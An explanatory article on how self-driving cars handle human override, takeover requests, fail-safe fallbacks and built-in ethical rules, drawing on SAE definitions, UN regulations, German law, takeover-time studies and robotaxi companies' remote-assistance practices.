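# Human override, fail-safe design and built-in ethics in self-driving vehicles

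## What override, fail-safe and built-in ethics mean in a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does the driver's work for some or all of a trip. Engineers call the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task an automated driving system, or ADS. People can still intervene. Someone in the car may be able to press a stop button or take the wheel, and a remote company employee may be able to send advice or, in some designs, steer. The car also has a routine for reaching safety when something breaks, and its software has rules and habits for dealing with other people on the road, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. These usually work together, but difficulties arise when a person tells the car to do something that conflicts with its rules or habits.

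In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016, first published in 2015 in the German collection *Autonomes Fahren*), the Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton wrote that every autonomous vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch, the "big red button", that returned control to the driver on demand. They asked whether it is ethical for a car to hand over control when it predicts an imminent collision, since the driver may have been busy with something else until a second before.

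Gerdes and Thornton compare the red button with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must obey human orders unless obeying would harm a human. The button instead puts the human's order above the protection of life. It is also unclear whether the car or the person can judge the danger better, since the car senses all round and probably does better in the dark, while the person has experience and can interpret the scene. Gerdes and Thornton thought that one or the other must have final authority, but that the choice was not obvious, and designers of commercial aircraft have chosen differently. They suggested that the answer probably depends on whether society comes to see these machines as more capable cars or as robots with their own agency and responsibility.

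The choice may not be all or nothing. A designer can let the person order a stop and let the software choose where. Some cars now have nobody to hand control to. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADSs) and adapted older vehicle regulations to cars without traditional driver controls. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human. One part of the package, draft Regulation No. 185, is still in its waiting period. The United Nations received the text on 28 July, and under its treaty notice (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months. If a car drives at least as well as a competent human, handing it to a distracted person seconds before a crash becomes harder to defend.

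### The driving task and who performs it

Regulators and standards bodies take much of their vocabulary from SAE International, an engineers' association. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving into strategic decisions (whether, when and where to go), tactical ones such as changing lanes or overtaking, and the split-second operational work of steering and braking. In the technical sense, the driving task covers only the tactical and operational work. A passenger who tells the car to overtake the lorry in front is therefore interfering with the driving, whereas changing the destination halfway is an ordinary instruction.

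The taxonomy runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation on any road that a typically skilled driver could manage. Questions about when a human may overrule the system, or the system a human, arise mostly at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot go on | What happens when a person asks to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver | The system disengages immediately |
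| 3, conditional automation | The ADS | A person who has to stay ready | The ADS disengages immediately |
| 4, high automation | The ADS | The ADS | The ADS may delay |

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch and correct it, so the system does not count as an ADS. The rules on driver control assistance systems in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, describe them as systems that "support – but do not replace – a driver".

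At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must remain available to take over. When the ADS detects that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, or that part of it has failed, it issues a takeover request and can keep driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready to drive. The system's design determines the person's role, whatever state the person is in, so SAE still classes someone who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat as the "fallback-ready user".

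The transport researcher Goodall had already worried about that gap between the role and the person filling it. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), first published in 2014, he disputes the view that ethical decisions at Levels 2 and 3 can be left to the human because one will always be there. He argues that drivers cannot safely take over at once and may have no time in an emergency to judge the situation. The car then keeps driving and makes the ethical decision by default. This is a good argument against a car that hands the problem back to its driver. It has less force against a driver who reaches for the wheel unprompted, because that driver has at least noticed something.

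At Level 4, everyone on board is a passenger while the ADS is on. If a passenger asks to drive, SAE allows the system to delay handing over control to smooth the transition or prevent a hazard. In a tight curve, it may hand over control gradually, as the passenger's steering shows that they are fully engaged in driving. In a fast, closely spaced convoy, it may leave the convoy first, since a human may not be able to drive safely that close to the car in front. But SAE expects a Level 3 system to hand over control on request, because the person may have felt a fault that the ADS does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part.

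How a car responds when someone grabs the wheel therefore depends on what the system relies on that person to do. SAE presents its levels as descriptions and imposes no requirements, so they don't settle what a car *ought* to do. They do suggest that the red-button puzzle presents too stark a choice, since the passenger in the convoy does get the wheel, but only later.

Levels 1 to 4 also have an operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends a feature to work, such as types of road, weather, hours of the day, speeds or a mapped area. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits can be imprecise. For example, a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines may use a digital map or follow the car ahead through a short faded stretch, and ask the person to take over only when the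 lines stay hidden for longer. SAE notes that manufacturers may also set limits with revenue in mind, so keeping a robotaxi within a city boundary is not necessarily a safety measure.

### Override, fallback and advice

An override is a human input that replaces, stops or changes what the ADS would otherwise do. A stop command is an instruction to halt or to switch off the driving function. A go command is an instruction to carry out a manoeuvre the ADS would not have chosen, such as driving on over an object in the lane. The two are worth considering separately because a mistaken stop usually does less damage than a mistaken go, though not in the fast lane of a motorway.

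"Red button" can mean a control that returns the driving to a person or one that tells the vehicle to stop. The button on the test cars returned the driving to a person. For vehicles without driver controls, SAE describes an emergency lever that passengers can pull to demand a stop. The automated driving system (ADS) then pulls onto the shoulder, if one is available, or stops in its path. Pulling the lever at the wrong moment could still be a bad idea, but it does not make an unprepared person take over the driving.

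A fallback is what the ADS or a person does when the ADS can no longer drive as intended, either because something has failed or because the car is leaving its operational design domain. When the ADS performs the fallback, it aims for a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill in the safest reachable place. A design is fail-safe to the extent that a failure leaves the car in such a state rather than a dangerous one. An override can look the same as a fallback from the outside, but it starts with a person's wish to intervene rather than a fault or a domain boundary. A driver who takes the wheel after a takeover request is performing the fallback. If she takes it on a clear day because the car is driving too slowly for her, she is overriding a system that works.

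Advice is also different, and the word "control" tends to hide the difference. SAE's drafters avoid the word, partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority. For example, a Level 4 passenger does none of the driving but can still have the authority to end it.

The distinction matters most for people who assist or drive the car remotely. In remote assistance, a person gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps doing all the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates and, under SAE's definition, has the authority to overrule the ADS on how the vehicle moves. The British standards body, BSI (2023), excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from its definition of remote assistance. Usage has not fully settled. A proposed text for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*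 of UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were never meant to differ, and that both cover support for an ADS that keeps performing the whole driving task.

Even a spoken order can be only an input in this sense. SAE does not class a police officer as a remote driver for announcing over a loudspeaker that a stop sign should be ignored. The officer has only created a condition for the ADS to sense. The order may be legally binding, but the software still has to detect it, interpret it and plan a path.

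### Safety limits, ethical rules and learned habits

An ethical constraint is a limit or priority that engineers build into the driving software to protect people or uphold a norm. For instance, Gerdes and Thornton propose a ranking that puts avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists first, above avoiding collisions with other vehicles.

In the code, such a rule can look exactly like a physical limit. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the mathematics that keeps the software from planning a tighter turn than the car can make will also keep it from crossing a double yellow line. The two differ in the reason for the limit, and one rough test is whether better hardware would change it. If the car had sensors that reached further through fog, its engineers could raise the speed at which it drives in fog, so that cap was a safety limit. Better sensors would not settle whether a cyclist's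 safety should rank above a passenger's, because that is an ethical choice.

UN regulators recently discussed a case that involves both safety and ethics. The May 2026 session report accompanying UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a proposal from a Sentient Futures expert to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft regulation already listed animal behaviours, as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, among the factors relevant to driving. Some experts wondered whether an automated driving system would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question to July. Detecting a deer in the road matters for safety because hitting one can kill the people in the car, but better detection will not settle the ethical question of whether the deer matters for its own sake.

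Few ethical constraints concern dramatic crashes. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) stresses that ethical decisions in driving extend far beyond extreme cases to ordinary situations in which several values compete and a human driver uses judgement without noticing.

A learned preference is a tendency that the software has picked up from driving data, ratings or human corrections. No one wrote it as a rule, and possibly no one knows about it until the car behaves unexpectedly. For example, an engineer can set the distance a car keeps from the vehicle ahead, or the software can learn it from thousands of human drivers. The behaviour it learns may be illegal. Gerdes and Thornton recall that Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other cars to stop fully, while human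 drivers kept rolling through. Software trained to imitate those drivers would have fitted in much better with the traffic, but it would have broken the law by failing to stop.

### Four kinds of conflict

A person may order a self-driving car to do something a rule forbids, and a car that understands the order but doesn't carry it out is refusing it. Suppose a delivery van has double-parked on a street with a double yellow line, and the passenger tells the car to go round it. Human drivers do this all the time. If the engineers have made the line an absolute limit, the car waits behind the van and adds to the obstruction, as in a similar simulation by Gerdes and Thornton. If the car is designed to avoid crossing the line but is allowed to, it can go round when nothing is coming. But where a bend hides the oncoming traffic, crossing could kill someone, and the passenger's hurry is a poor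 reason to take that risk.

In the red-button case, a person takes control just before a crash that the car foresees. Suppose the car is braking hard behind a stopped lorry and estimates that it will stop in time. The driver looks up, sees only the lorry, and steers sharply towards a lane with a motorcyclist in it. The dispute is over who should be driving for the next two seconds, not whether the car should break a rule. Locking the driver out looks attractive if the car's estimate is right, but if the estimate is wrong, say because the road is icier than the software assumes, the lockout removes the last chance of avoiding the lorry.

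In a third kind of conflict, a person's report contradicts the car's sensors. SAE gives the example of an ADS that stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. They disagree about a fact rather than about values, since the assistant would stop for a child and the ADS is allowed to drive over a bag. The decision should therefore follow the better evidence. The assistant may well have it in daylight, but at night the car's other sensors may detect something that the camera image doesn't show. Real cases can combine different kinds of conflict. The passenger stuck behind the van might add that she can see the road is clear, which would make the argument about the rule partly an argument about evidence.

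Finally, a person may correct a habit that the vehicle has learned. A car passes cyclists with a gap that its owner finds too small, and every morning she nudges it further out. Nothing has failed, both distances are legal, and the car has located the cyclist correctly. She wants the car to leave the wider gap on future drives too. A disagreement about a bag or a yellow line is over once the car moves on, but the software must either keep or discard a correction. Not every correction will be as considerate as hers, since another owner who is late for work might nudge the car closer to cyclists.

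## How a driver takes control back

A driver usually takes back control by taking hold of the wheel or pressing a pedal. The car's software then has to work out from a few sensor readings whether the driver meant to take over. If it gives up control too readily, a knee that knocks the wheel can leave the car at motorway speed with nobody driving. If it responds too slowly, the steering motor works against a driver who may have seen something the sensors missed.

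### How the software reads a hand or a foot

Cars with electric power steering commonly measure steering effort with a torsion bar, a thin metal rod between the steering wheel and the steering gear. When the driver turns the wheel against resistance, the rod twists slightly, and a sensor converts the twist into a measurement of torque, or turning force. While the ADS is driving, an electric motor moves the same steering gear, which also turns the steering wheel. Because the wheel has weight, it lags a little and twists the rod even when nobody is touching it. A pothole can also twist the rod. The software therefore has to estimate how much twist the motor and the road would produce on their own, and attribute only the rest to the driver.

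The software then applies a threshold, usually of both force and duration. Suppose, for illustration, that a pull counts as an override only if it exceeds three newton metres for a fifth of a second. An elbow that bumps the wheel may reach the force but not the duration, while a hand resting on the rim stays there long enough but hardly pulls. A driver who swerves round a ladder in the road meets both conditions, but at 100 km/h the car travels about 5.6 metres during that fifth of a second. Raising the threshold filters out more accidental pulls but adds delay, and it can also prevent a driver who steers gently from taking control. Some cars add a sensor in the rim that detects the touch of a hand. This helps to distinguish a driver's pull from a pothole's jolt, but not a driver who wants to steer from one who is shifting in her seat.

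Pedals are easier to interpret because an ADS can usually brake and accelerate without moving them, so when a pedal goes down, a foot has normally pressed it. For the brake, the software can compare the deceleration the driver wants with what the ADS is already applying, and use the greater. The accelerator needs more caution because pressing it tells the car to speed up, and the car in front may be close.

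UN Regulation No. 157, which the UN vehicle forum adopted in 2020 as the first international rule for a Level 3 system, turns these engineering choices into requirements. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway lane. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the speed limit for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h. The steering threshold must include a force and a duration, and must take account of whether the driver seems attentive. A manufacturer can therefore let a light pull on the wheel override the system when the driver is looking at the road, but require a firmer one when she is looking at her lap.

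Braking overrides the system when the driver brakes harder than the system does. The accelerator may override it too, but only within the regulation's other safety requirements. Neither pedal switches the system off unless the driver is also holding the wheel. If the driver presses a pedal firmly with no hands on the wheel, the system requests a takeover and keeps steering in the meantime. This is sensible, since a driver may brake without being ready to steer. The off switch may likewise need a double or long press, and the manufacturer must make sure that the driver is holding the wheel when using it.

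The regulation also lets the car reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would create an imminent risk of collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed. International rules therefore do not require a Level 3 motorway car to have Gerdes and Thornton's big red button, which returns control on demand whatever is about to happen.

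### The takeover request and its ten seconds

The car often starts the handover by issuing a takeover request, which Regulation No. 157 calls a transition demand. If an event that the system cannot handle is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. If the event is unexpected, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the event.

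The request starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds, it must become more intense and, unless the car is standing still, include something the driver can feel, such as a shaking seat or a tug on the belt. It stays at that level until the driver takes over or the fallback begins. If the driver does not respond, the fallback may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request starts, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once.

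At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 metres a second, or 111 metres in four seconds and about 278 in ten. If the system slows the car gently, by one metre per second every second, it travels about 228 metres in ten seconds and slows to 64 km/h. At 130 km/h without slowing, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds.

The system must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before starting the fallback, but something may happen sooner. A lorry that stops 100 metres ahead is 3.6 seconds away at 100 km/h. The system must deal with it alone, because it remains responsible for avoiding collisions while the request is running.

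A takeover request is also useless if nobody is there to notice it, so the car must check that the driver is in her seat, wearing her belt and available to drive. It needs at least two separate signs of availability from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the car's controls. If it can't find them, it warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. Taking hold of the wheel ends the request only if she also appears attentive, which means looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or turning her head towards the driving task.

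In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted further amendments to Regulation No. 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle regulations, the amendments cover safety management and activating the system in different territories.

### How long people take

Ten seconds seems generous compared with the results of most takeover experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to intervene after a takeover request or a critical event on the road. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that kept their eyes off the road. They were quicker in urgent situations, when a sound or vibration accompanied the request, and when they had already been through a takeover in the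 same experiment.

Practice makes average takeover performance in simulator studies look better than it should. Volunteers may face several takeovers in an hour and come to expect the next one, while the owner of a reliable car may not have had one for months.

The range is also much wider than the average suggests. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, reviews earlier research on partially automated driving and reports emergency response times from 1.2 to 15 seconds. It also cites a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people drove a simulated car at 70 miles per hour, with and without another task to occupy them. These drivers could take over at their own pace, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Nobody was in danger, so a slow response was not necessarily a bad one. The slower drivers may have chosen to take over carefully.

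Other researchers set the warning time in advance and measured how well people drove after taking over. Damböck and colleagues, cited by Banks and colleagues, gave drivers four, six or eight seconds. With eight, performance was not significantly different from ordinary manual driving, although that doesn't prove it was equally good. Gold and colleagues thought seven seconds was enough. In their simulator, drivers given five seconds reacted faster than those given seven but generally took over less well, so judging by reaction time alone would have wrongly favored the shorter warning.

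| What the figure measures | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest emergency response in the review | 1.2 s | 33 m |
| Notice at which Damböck and colleagues found no significant difference from manual driving | 8 s | 222 m |
| Earliest fallback for an unresponsive driver under Regulation No. 157 | 10 s | 278 m |
| Slowest emergency response in the review | 15 s | 417 m |
| Slowest self-paced takeover | 25.7 s | 714 m |
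| Time to steady the steering after a takeover | 35–40 s | 972–1,111 m |

The last row measures something different from the others. Reaction time is counted only until the driver touches the wheel or a pedal. She may still have to find out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are approaching and what her own car was about to do. Banks and colleagues cite research in which drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after partial automation handed back control, and other work suggesting that most errors come in the seconds just after a takeover. They add that being startled, or confused about which mode the car is in, can make those seconds worse.

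Steadying the car is also different from understanding the traffic. A driver can drift slightly within her lane while fully aware of the van beside her, or steer perfectly without having seen it. Banks and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Louw that an objective measure of the quality and safety of a handover is needed even more urgently than adequate warning. A car can measure fairly easily whether a driver has looked at a mirror, but it is much harder to establish whether she took in what was there. Regulation No. 157 accepts signs such as the direction of her gaze.

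Ten seconds is enough for most people to get their hands on the wheel, but it is too short for the slowest drivers in these experiments and well short of the time some need before they drive steadily. Engineers commonly design for the 90th percentile, but a response time set that way would still be too short for one driver in ten. Eriksson and Stanton argue that manufacturers should design handovers for a wider range of people instead of relying on median times. Most of this research was done in simulators, and much of it before Level 3 cars went on sale. The exact times may not apply to current cars and warning systems, but drivers probably still take longer to drive well than to touch the wheel.

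Level 2 drivers have a harder job in one respect, because their system may fail without issuing a request to take over. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit a lorry's trailer crossing a road near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The car gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver took no evasive action. Banks and colleagues report that the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37-minute journey. They take this to mean that he was mostly driving hands-free. They may well be right, but the car detected hands by measuring steering torque, which can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel. The torque measurement also could not show whether he was watching the road.

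Newer rules for Level 2 cars rely more on the driver's eyes. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that people become less attentive as these systems improve. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls it a "recipe for disaster" to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene "in a split second". The takeover experiments support his point about the split second, since even the fastest emergency response in the review took 1.2 seconds.

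### What the law requires

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Under an amendment in force since 2016, a system that influences driving complies if it meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore doesn't require a system that meets the UN regulations to be overridable as well. Article 34*bis*, in force since July 2022, goes further. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic law and any applicable international technical rules, though only within the territory of the country whose law applies.

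German law is firmer about the driver's power to intervene. Section 1a of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act as last amended in May 2026, applies to cars whose driver may have to resume driving. The driver must be able to override or deactivate the automated function manually at any time. The function must also detect when she needs to drive and alert her by light, sound, touch or another perceptible signal with "sufficient time reserve", which the Act does not specify in seconds. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these conditions.

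Section 1b allows the driver to turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, but she must remain alert enough to resume driving without undue delay when the system requests it. The same duty applies without a request if she notices, or obvious circumstances ought to make her notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold, for example because she smells burning. A driver who is asleep would be unable to respond to a request or notice such a problem.

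"Without undue delay" is my translation's problem as much as the driver's.

The German word is *unverzüglich*, which lawyers read as "without culpable hesitation". On that reading, a driver who spends two seconds checking her mirrors before taking the wheel has probably done nothing wrong, and given the experiments, checking was probably the better choice.

The phrase "at any time" is harder to reconcile with Regulation No. 157, which allows a car to suppress an input that would cause a collision. Section 1a of the German Act has no such exception, yet it also requires the automated function to comply with the applicable international rules or hold a European type approval. One way to reconcile them is to say that a brief suppression limits the effect of an override without removing the driver's power to override. This reading suits manufacturers, but a driver whose steering does nothing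 for a second may see little difference.

### Regulation No. 185 and the unsafe takeover

The UN vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026. Its scope is far wider than motorway lane keeping. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation's waiting period runs until about the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. More than one-fifth of the participating countries would have to object to stop it, according to the United Nations.

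The new regulation also assesses safety differently. In a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that it relies less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe). This gives manufacturers room to design a handover around a particular vehicle, and puts more weight on the judgement of whoever assesses their argument.

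Regulation No. 185 treats a handover as a deactivation procedure with a beginning and an end. The user has to be "suitably engaged", and one sign of this is where she is looking. Drafting papers from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divide the relevant area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the situation, she may need to look at only one of these or at several. While the system is driving, it must also keep showing her the information she would need to take over, for instance through dashboard colours or ambient lighting.

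A procedure with conditions allows delay when an immediate takeover would be unsafe. It is less clear whether the system may refuse a request altogether. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for a change to the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper, readers could misinterpret the regulation as requiring the ADS to begin deactivation whenever a user requests it. For systems that can reach safety without a human driver, they want the regulation to state that deactivation may begin only if the ADS assesses the person as available to drive.

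Their other proposals describe how a careful handover might work. Suppose a driver is watching a film on the car's screen and asks to drive. The film stops, and a visual signal, with a sound or vibration, marks the start of the handover. As she begins to steer, the ADS gradually reduces its own steering. If the car starts to respond unsafely, the ADS may increase its control again. If she is still not suitably engaged when the available time runs out, the ADS ends the handover and tells her why. It may then go on driving because she made the request, whereas it would have to carry out a fallback if it had made the request itself.

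The same group wants a better test of engagement than contact with the steering wheel. The user would have to be physically in position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer. This comes closer to testing whether she can drive, though a few seconds of good steering are little evidence that she has noticed a motorcycle behind her.

A gradual handover has its own risk, as SAE's example of the broken suspension part shows. The fault that made the driver ask for the wheel may also make the car respond badly to her steering. If the ADS then took back control, it would be acting on less complete information than the driver has. The proposals give no obvious way to distinguish this case from a clumsy takeover.

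Gradual handovers also blur who is driving, because the person and the automated system both steer for a few seconds. The motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system performs the driving task. Under the German Act, the person who switched on the system counts as the driver throughout, even while she isn't steering, so she could be the legal driver during a handover that the car can still cancel.

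None of these amendments is law. A new UN working group is due to begin meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its deadline for draft changes is January 2029. Until then, manufacturers and approval authorities will have to work from the adopted wording and a guidance document that can explain the requirements but cannot add to them.

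## How passengers, remote staff and emergency services intervene

Robotaxi riders usually sit in the back, and some of the newest vehicles have no driver's seat. To change what the car does, a rider can press a button or talk to the company's staff, who may be on another continent. A firefighter in the street has to reach the same staff or influence the car through what its sensors can detect. Companies differ in what they allow riders, staff and firefighters to order the car to do.

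### What a passenger can order

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, gives its riders a pull-over button on the cabin screen and in the phone app. When a rider presses it, the software chooses where to stop, and the car drives on until it can let the rider out safely, which may take a while on a long bridge. An emergency-stop switch halts the car as soon as possible, wherever it is. The pull-over button suits a rider who feels sick, but one who smells smoke may need to stop at once, even if the car then blocks a lane. According to Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's summary of the country's remote-driving rules, a car steered from a control centre must have an emergency-stop switch for the people on board.

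Passengers have almost no way to tell the car to go. A rider can change her destination, but she can't make the car pull out around a van. This limit is usually sensible, since riders may be drunk, very young or in a hurry, but it works badly when staying put is dangerous. If a stranger stands in front of the car and beats on the window, a stop button doesn't help, and the rider has to persuade someone at the company to get her away.

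Passengers also have to be awake to press a button. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on the way home from a birthday party in Los Angeles and woke to firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

### Cars without a steering wheel or a brake pedal

On 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, cleared Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. Zoox had offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, but still needed state and local approval before it could charge. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) also reports that a rule NHTSA proposed in June to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was still pending.

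NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, argues that the old standards assume a human driver because nobody in the 1970s or 1980s could foresee self-driving cars. That is a good reason to stop requiring windscreen wipers, but dropping the brake pedal is harder to justify. In most cars the pedal has a hydraulic connection to the brakes, so pressing it can stop the car even if the software fails, whereas a touchscreen button works only if the software responds. A manufacturer could wire a switch more directly to the brakes, but then any passenger could stop the car abruptly in fast traffic.

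Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had made promises without supporting data. Outsiders can't easily supply the data themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, which makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate.

### From the car's question to its next movement

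Much of what the public knows about remote staff comes from an investigation by the US senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and in March he published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The companies' letters are often more informative than the findings. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the driverless lorry company's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because its own agents do not monitor cars continuously.

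At Waymo, the car initiates contact with remote staff. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the ADS cannot determine which lane they close. The ADS sends a question, which the company's system routes to an available agent with the right certification. The agent sees live pictures from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the situation.

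In the simplest case, the agent answers with a fact, such as which lane is closed. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps driving or waiting, using the information it has. According to Waymo's letter, the ADS resolves the vast majority of its queries before an agent answers.

When an answer arrives, the ADS compares it with current sensor data, and the car moves, waits or stops. In one of Waymo's videos, the car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space and the agent proposes a route back into traffic. The agent then returns to a pool to await a request from another car. If the car remains stuck, a roadside crew collects it.

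When a Motional car needs help, it stops safely and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded drop-off area.

Some of these answers go further than the word "advice" suggests. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, but on one narrow, blocked street an agent guided a car to use one to make way for a truck. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. In both cases a person lifts a limit that the software would otherwise obey. This is close to a go command, even though the ADS still steers and decides when the way is clear.

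### Where advice ends and remote driving begins

Remote agents at Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro cannot steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle. Waymo has not used remote driving either, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped partly in the lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

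Tesla's remote staff can do considerably more. According to Tesla's letter, they can change the car's path or destination, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, lock and unlock the doors, and reboot its systems. They can also talk over an audio link to a rider who asks for help. As a last resort, staff can drive the car remotely, but they can take control only if the ADS grants access and the car is moving at 2 mph or less. They cannot drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h).

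Tesla's reason is that a remote driver can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a first responder or a company employee to arrive. But the ADS must grant access first, and the fault that stranded the car might also stop it from doing so. Someone would then have to come and fetch the car.

Chinese companies may rely more on remote driving. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use operators who can drive the vehicles remotely.

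### How far a car travels during the delay

A signal takes time to travel between the car and the agent, and the car may be moving all the while. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres a second, so a delay of 250 milliseconds corresponds to about 3.5 metres. The companies gave Markey's office these figures for travel in one direction:

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m |
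| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.6 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.9 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Tesla's omission is more serious because its staff can drive the cars remotely. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car covers about 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the low speed makes up for a good deal of delay.

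Waymo argued that network quality matters more than distance, and Senator Markey's office replied that the company's own figures undermine this. Physics partly supports the senator. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's agents are 8,500 miles away, in the Philippines. Light in an optical fibre takes nearly 70 milliseconds to cover that distance in a straight line, so much of the extra 100 milliseconds of delay would remain even with better equipment.

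For remote assistance, however, the network causes only a small part of the delay. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, mostly because the agent has to look and think, and a car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in five seconds. An agent who took that long could not help with an imminent collision even if the connection had no delay, and Waymo does not use agents for that. The greater danger is that an answer that was right for the picture on the agent's screen is wrong by the time it reaches the car. Markey's office says this may have happened when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

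Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance, and no federal standard sets one.

### How often people step in

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff help the cars. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests would not be informative, since the ADS resolves most of them by itself. That's a fair point about requests, but Waymo also didn't tell Markey what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which he had asked for. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Motional has not published the total number of interactions, so these percentages can't show whether its cars need less help overall.

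Waymo has too few remote agents to be driving its cars from start to finish. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week, which is roughly 2,400 rides an hour, or 34 for each agent. Even working without pause, an agent would average less than two minutes per ride. Two minutes of help per ride would still be a lot, but the real figure is probably far lower.

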